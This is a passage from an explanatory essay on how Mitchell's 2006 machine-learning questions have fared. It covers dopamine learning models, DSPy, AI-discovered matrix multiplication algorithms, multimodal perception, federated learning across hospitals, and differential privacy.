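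Standard TD learning does not predict this rule, because the modeler chooses the size of each correction. ANCCR does predict it, since it updates the link between cue and reward only when a reward arrives. Burke and colleagues could make a TD model fit the licking data approximately by scaling its corrections to the time between rewards, but the theory does not require this scaling. They also found that the dip in dopamine at a missing reward appeared long after the response to the tone, on average after 107 unrewarded trials instead of 25. Ordinary TD learning predicts that the dip should appear at least as early as the response to the tone.

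These results are a serious problem for the textbook account, though they come from the laboratory that proposed ANCCR, and the reply from Uchida's group predates them. Dopamine is less clear evidence for TD learning than it was in 2006. It is still good evidence that machine learning can help explain animal learning, because TD learning and ANCCR are both algorithms precise enough for experiments to refute.

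A second experiment measured how far ahead the neurons predict. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained eight mice on four odors, which signaled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They estimated a discount factor γ for each of 50 dopamine neurons. The average was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. For a neuron with a γ of 0.56, water 3.75 seconds away is worth about 11% of its full value, while for one with a γ of 0.9 it is worth 67%. The researchers tested 43 neurons in a second task, and their discount factors in the two tasks were moderately correlated (r = 0.45), so the differences between neurons are probably not just noise.

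Having several discount factors is useful because a learner with only one can't always separate the size of a reward from its timing. If γ is 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 2 in two seconds both have a value of 0.5. With a γ of 0.9, their values are 0.9 and 1.62, so a learner that uses both factors can tell them apart. Masset and colleagues could use the neurons' combined responses to estimate the delay each odor signaled. However, the neurons' discount factors didn't correlate with the mice's own discounting, as measured by how fast the mice licked while waiting for the water, so it isn't clear how the mice use this information. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals in different parts of the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, also have different time horizons.

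Researchers have made some progress on fear and forgetting too. Burke and colleagues found that when the time between electric shocks was tripled, mice needed only about a third as many shocks to learn a warning tone. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, studied how mice unlearn a tone that used to predict sugar water. When mice heard the tone repeatedly without a reward, they stopped licking, but they relearned within a few trials once the rewards returned, so the memory had survived. Other mice also got rewards after a different tone during the unlearning phase. They relearned the first tone as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40% never relearned it. Suppressing dopamine when those other rewards arrived preserved the memory. ANCCR predicts this, since a reward that arrives without the first tone weakens the link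 between them.

TD learning still largely leaves out motivation. Hunger or thirst changes how rewarding an animal finds food or water, but TD learning treats the reward, r, as given.

### Brain images and teaching

Mitchell studied the human brain himself. For *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns* (2008), he and six coauthors, including the psychologist Marcel Just, scanned the brains of nine people thinking about 60 concrete nouns, such as "celery" and "airplane". They described each noun by how often it appeared near 25 verbs, such as "eat" and "push", in a large collection of text. A program then learned how much each verb contributed to the activity at each point in the brain.

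To test the program, the researchers trained it on 58 nouns, then had it predict brain images for the other two and match the two real images to the right words. It succeeded 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Patterns in text therefore contain information about how the brain represents meaning, which fits the later success of language models. But the experiment provides little evidence about how people learn, because the participants already knew the words.

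Mitchell also hoped for better ways to teach students. The clearest benefits so far have come from using machine learning as a tool. Burr Settles and Brendan Meeder (2016), in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning*, fitted a model of forgetting to data from the language app Duolingo and used it to schedule reviews. Daily use of the app rose by 12%, though this doesn't show that people learned more. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, measured learning in a randomized trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Students learned about twice as much with an AI tutor as in class. The tutor's design followed established teaching research, not a theory of learning shared by machines and people, and no one seems to have shown that such a theory improves teaching.

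### Programs with parts to be learned

Mitchell's third longer-term question is whether programming languages could have machine learning built in. In 2006, programmers typically trained a model separately and then connected it to hand-written software. He proposed a language in which the programmer writes some subroutines and marks others as "to be learned". For these, the programmer would declare the inputs and outputs and choose a learning algorithm that the language provides. The language would also need ways to specify what training each subroutine gets and when, and safeguards against arbitrary changes to the program's behavior.

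DSPy, which Omar Khattab and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere described in *DSPy* (2023), is close to this proposal, though it is a Python library rather than a new language. To route customer emails, for example, a programmer declares a subroutine that takes an email and returns a department, and writes by hand the code that forwards the message. A language model serves as the learned subroutine and chooses the department.

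Next, the programmer supplies sample emails and a function that scores the answers, and picks one of DSPy's optimizers. These correspond closely to Mitchell's E, P and learning algorithm. A simple optimizer runs the program on the samples, keeps the runs that score well and adds them to the model's instructions as worked examples. Other optimizers rewrite the instructions or adjust the model's weights. Khattab and colleagues report that programs optimized this way generally beat standard few-example prompts by over 25% on GPT-3.5 and by over 65% on a smaller open model.

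DSPy's safeguards are more limited. Learning normally happens before the program goes into use, so the instructions don't change until the programmer runs the optimizer again. The programmer can also restrict the output to a list of real departments. But the average score can improve even if the program makes new errors on types of email that are missing from the samples, and replacing the language model can change the behavior of every learned subroutine at once.

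### Matrix multiplication and AI-written code

Mitchell expected machine learning to take over a growing share of software, but he thought it "may never be useful" for some applications. His example was writing programs to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). This seemed a safe choice because the task has an exact definition and people already had good algorithms for it.

The usual method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method twice reduces the multiplications needed for 4×4 matrices from 64 to 49.

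In 2022 Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues at DeepMind presented AlphaTensor in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. They turned the search for an algorithm into a game. The game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the multiplication task. Each move subtracts a simple pattern, which corresponds to one multiplication, and the aim is to reach a table of zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor learned to play the game and found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but the method works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

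Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines language models, which propose changes to a program, with automatic tests that score the results. The best programs become the starting point for further changes. It found a method for multiplying 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, which include ordinary numbers, that takes 48 multiplications. The saving is only 2%, but it compounds when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, reaching about 10% for 1,024×1,024 matrices. On real hardware, other overheads can outweigh this saving. AlphaEvolve also found a 23% speedup for a matrix multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their total training time by 1%.

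So Mitchell's example turned out to be wrong. The finished programs don't learn anything, but machine learning was useful for writing them.

Mitchell's proposed language divides a program into parts that people write and parts that a machine learns. He didn't anticipate that a learned system would also write the parts he left to people. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and engineers spend more of their time giving instructions and checking results. A programmer who declares a subroutine's inputs and outputs can now often have a language model write the body as ordinary code. People can read and test this code, and it stays the same until someone changes it, so it is better protected against arbitrary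 changes than most learned subroutines are.

### Perception

Mitchell's last question is whether computer perception will merge with machine learning, and whether researchers can develop a general theory of perception based on learning. He was particularly interested in machines that predict one sense from another. A video of a barking dog, for example, contains a picture and a sound, so each can serve as the training signal for the other without labels. This idea is related to his theorem with Blum, in which two classifiers with different evidence train each other.

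Relja Arandjelović and Andrew Zisserman tested a simple version in *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017). They gave a neural network one video frame and one second of sound, and trained it to predict whether both came from the same video. To do this well, the network had to learn what things sound like. A simple classifier using the network's sound features then correctly identified 79% of recordings in a test with 50 types of sound, such as rain and barking dogs, compared with about 81% for people.

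In practice, perception has merged with machine learning almost completely. Qwen3-Omni, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2025, processes text, images, sound and video in one system and can answer in speech. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), it had the best results of any model on 22 of 36 tests of hearing or combined hearing and vision. Its developers trained the part that processes sound on 20 million hours of labeled audio, and much of the rest of its training linked sounds and images to text, so it didn't learn mainly by predicting one sense from another. It also lacks touch, one of the senses Mitchell included.

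Theory is much less advanced. One candidate theory comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT. They argue that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways, because the same world produced all the data. They found that better language models match vision models more closely in which things they represent as similar. The match reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether the remaining gap is mostly noise or a real difference. They also point out that some information exists in only one medium. For example, no description fully conveys what it is like to see a total eclipse. A general theory would have to predict how much a learner can find out about one sense from another, and how much data it needs. Blum and Mitchell's theorem does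 something like this for two sources of evidence that are independent given the right answer, but the sights and sounds in a real video rarely meet that condition.

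## Data mining and privacy

NELL learned from public web pages, but much of the most useful data is private. Mitchell asks in his essay how far people can have both data privacy and the benefits of data mining. His example is a medical diagnosis program that learns from the records of every hospital in the world. Nobody was building one in 2006, and he thought privacy was the main reason.

Mitchell suggests that it may not be necessary to choose between data mining and privacy. Hospitals could pass around a learning algorithm instead of sending their patient records to a central database. Each would run the algorithm on its own records, under suitable restrictions, and send it to the next.

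He names two lines of research that this idea could build on. One is statistical work on disclosure, which began with efforts to publish tables without revealing any one person's data. If a table gives the average income of dentists in a village with one dentist, it reveals that dentist's income. Statisticians merge or remove such entries, or change the numbers slightly. Stephen Fienberg, who helped found CALD, worked on this problem.

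The other approach is cryptography, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose two hospitals agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its count of diabetes patients, and the other subtracts it from its count. Adding the two results gives the correct total, but neither result alone reveals a hospital's count. In practice this takes at least three hospitals, because with two, each can subtract its own count from the total to find the other's.

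### Passing a model around

A model with only one weight can show what can go wrong with Mitchell's scheme. The weight is the number of days the model predicts any patient will stay in the hospital after a certain operation. Hospital A's 300 patients stayed an average of 4 days, and hospital B's 100 patients stayed an average of 8. The prediction that minimizes squared error across all 400 patients is their average stay of 5 days.

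Hospital A trains the model first and gets a weight of 4. Hospital B then trains it on its own patients until it stops improving, and the weight ends up at 8. This erases what the model learned from hospital A, just as a language model can lose old material when it trains only on new examples. If the hospitals train in the opposite order, the weight ends up at 4.

Federated learning avoids this by having the hospitals train at the same time. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed the standard method, federated averaging, at Google. They designed it for phones, where the data might be everything a person types. It repeats three steps:

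1. A central server sends the current model to the sites, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each site trains the model on its own records.
3. The sites send back their versions, and the server averages them.

The average gives more weight to sites with more records. If site k has n_k of the n records and returns the weights w_k, the new model is

w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + … + (n_K/n)w_K.

For the two hospitals this is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5, the same answer as with pooled records.

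Averaging two good neural networks can produce a very bad one. McMahan and his coauthors found this when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights. When both networks started from the same random weights, their average did better on the full data set than either network alone. This is why the server sends every site the same model at the start of each round.

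If each site makes only one small correction, based on all its records, the weighted average equals the correction that pooled data would have produced, but the sites have to communicate after every correction. Longer local training loses this exact match, but in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues it cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

### A test with ten hospitals' data

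Sheller, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Federated learning in medicine*, compared Mitchell's scheme with federated averaging. They trained networks to mark diseased tissue in brain scans of 210 tumor patients from ten institutions. They measured how well the networks' markings matched those of experts with the Dice score, which is twice the area both marked divided by the sum of the areas each marked. A perfect match scores 1.

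They tested the networks on 55 further patients from the same public collection, and on patients from two outside hospitals, Washington University and MD Anderson:

| Training | Same collection | Washington University | MD Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institution alone, average of ten | 0.732 | 0.666 | 0.705 |
| Largest institution alone | 0.826 | 0.731 | 0.773 |
| One pass from site to site | 0.833 | 0.751 | 0.781 |
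| Federated averaging | 0.858 | 0.771 | 0.820 |
| Pooled records | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.828 |

On the first test, federated averaging achieved about 96% of the improvement that pooling the records would have given over an average institution working alone. It needed a little over twice as many passes through the data as pooling did.

Mitchell's scheme did much better than the average institution but only slightly better than the largest, which had 88 of the 210 patients. The model went from the smallest site to the largest, so the largest trained it last, and most of the final model's quality may come from that site. A single trip was not enough, but a close variant worked. Sending the model around repeatedly, with a short turn at each site, raised the score to 0.855, though the sites had to compare their best models at the end and the results were less stable than with federated averaging.

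The experiment was a simulation, since the researchers already had all the scans and divided them by institution. In 2022, Sarthak Pati and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, used a real federation to train a tumor model at 71 sites on six continents with data from 6,314 patients. Their model marked the full extent of tumors 23% better than one trained on public data.

### What a model can reveal

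A model contains information about its training data, so keeping the records in place is not enough to keep them private. For example, in the one-weight model, Hospital B reports an average of 8 days for 100 patients, or 800 days in total. A week later it reports an average of 9 days for 101 patients, or 909 days in total, so the new patient must have stayed 109 days.

McMahan and colleagues describe a simple text model with a separate weight for each word. A phone's update to this model changes only the weights of words its owner typed, so it reveals exactly which words those were. The combined update from many phones to a large network is harder to decode, but attacks are still possible.

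Sheller and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct approximate training data from a finished model's weights. A dishonest participant can make this easier by tampering with training so that the model stores more about other hospitals' patients than its task requires. Cryptography can hide each hospital's update from the server with random numbers that cancel out, as in the diabetes count, but it doesn't limit what attackers can learn from the final model.

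### Differential privacy

A way to set such a limit already existed when Mitchell published his essay. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, had presented it at a cryptography conference that March. In their setup, a trusted server holds the records and adds random noise to every answer it gives. The guarantee is now called differential privacy. A randomized procedure M has it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible results,

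Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so a result that would have a 10% chance without a certain patient's records has between a 6% and a 16.5% chance with them. An attacker who sees the result therefore learns little about whether the patient's records were used or what was in them.

The definition doesn't prevent anyone from learning general facts. If hospital records show that smokers often get a certain disease, an insurer can apply this to a smoker whose records were not in the database. Some people would consider that a harm too, but learning such facts is also the benefit of data mining, and no method could prevent it without making the data useless.

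Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. One patient can change this count by at most 1. The hospital adds noise from a Laplace distribution, in which the probability density of an error x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), and sets the scale b to 1/ε. If the true count changes by 1, the density at any published number changes by a factor of at most e^(1/b), which is e^ε, as the definition requires. The hospital needs to count patients instead of visits, because a patient with 30 visits would change a count of visits by 30, and the noise would be far too small to hide that. Damien Desfontaines makes the same point in *Lowering the cost of anonymization* (2020) with the example of a website's access log.

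When ε is 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. That is an error of about 0.03% in a count of 10,000 patients, which hardly matters. In a count of 10 it is 28%, and the published number will be off by more than 5 about one time in twelve. Mitchell was right to ask "to what degree", because hospitals can have a lot of privacy and nearly all the benefit when they study common conditions, but not when they study rare ones.

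Privacy also depends on the number of questions. If the server answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and reduce the standard deviation to 0.28. The definition accounts for this because the values of ε add up. A hundred answers at 0.5 each have a total ε of 50, which is practically no protection. The server therefore has to stop answering at some point or add more noise to each answer.

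Averages require one more step, because a single very long stay can change them a lot. Hospital B could count any stay of more than 30 days as 30. One patient then changes the total by at most 30 days, so at the same ε the noise has a scale of 60 and a standard deviation of about 85 days. This hides the patient who stayed 109 days. In the average, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.84 days for 101 patients, but it would be less than 0.01 days for 10,000.

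Developers can train neural networks privately in much the same way. At each step they cap how far any one example can move the weights, then add noise to the combined update. The noise makes learning less efficient, and large models take many steps.

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, gives an idea of how much usefulness a model loses to differential privacy. It is a language model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start at an ε of 2. Google found it about as useful as models from roughly five years earlier that were trained without differential privacy. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not to each person, and is weaker for a fact that appears in many sequences. To protect each patient, a hospital that trained a model this way on its doctors' notes would have to treat all of a patient's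 notes as one unit, which would require more noise or more patients.

### What still keeps hospitals from sharing

Differential privacy and federated learning protect against different risks. The US standards agency NIST points out in its slides *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that adding noise to published answers doesn't necessarily protect the stored records if someone hacks the server. Federated learning helps because there is no central store of records to hack. A group of hospitals can use both methods, but some problems will remain.

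Some of these problems are legal, because hospitals have to comply with health privacy law, such as HIPAA in the United States, and with general data protection law in Europe. Federated learning makes compliance easier, but Sheller and colleagues say that participants must still analyze the privacy risks themselves and check who they are working with. Hospitals can also find it hard to judge how much protection a vendor's promise of differential privacy provides. NIST finalized its guidelines in 2025 partly to help organizations understand such claims.

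Other problems would remain even if patients' privacy were fully protected. Hospitals use different scanners and settings, so routine scans are often of limited use in large studies unless the hospitals first agree on how to process them. Someone also has to label the data. In the brain tumor collection, clinical experts approved the markings on every scan.

Hospitals also differ in how much they have to gain from joining a federation. In the ten-institution test, the largest institution, whose data the others needed most, had the least reason to take part. Joining would have raised its score from 0.826 to 0.858, while the other nine would have gone from an average of 0.722 to 0.858.

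### The passage on ethics

In the essay's passage on ethics, Mitchell writes that some privacy questions need social policy and public involvement as well as technical work.

Mitchell later served with Fienberg and Cynthia Dwork on the committee that wrote the National Academy of Sciences' *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). The committee concluded that identifying terrorists automatically by data mining was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal. False alarms are a large part of the problem. If one person in a million is a terrorist and a program classifies 99% of people correctly, it will flag about 10,000 innocent people for every terrorist it finds. Even with better cryptography, the loss of privacy would be large and the benefit small.

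Anyone who uses differential privacy has to make a choice of this kind every time. The mathematics gives the error for each value of ε, but not which value is acceptable. The choice also affects some people more than others because the same noise has a bigger impact on small groups, as the NIST slides note. Patients with a rare disease may need research more than most, but they would have to accept weaker privacy than patients with a common disease for their records to produce useful results.
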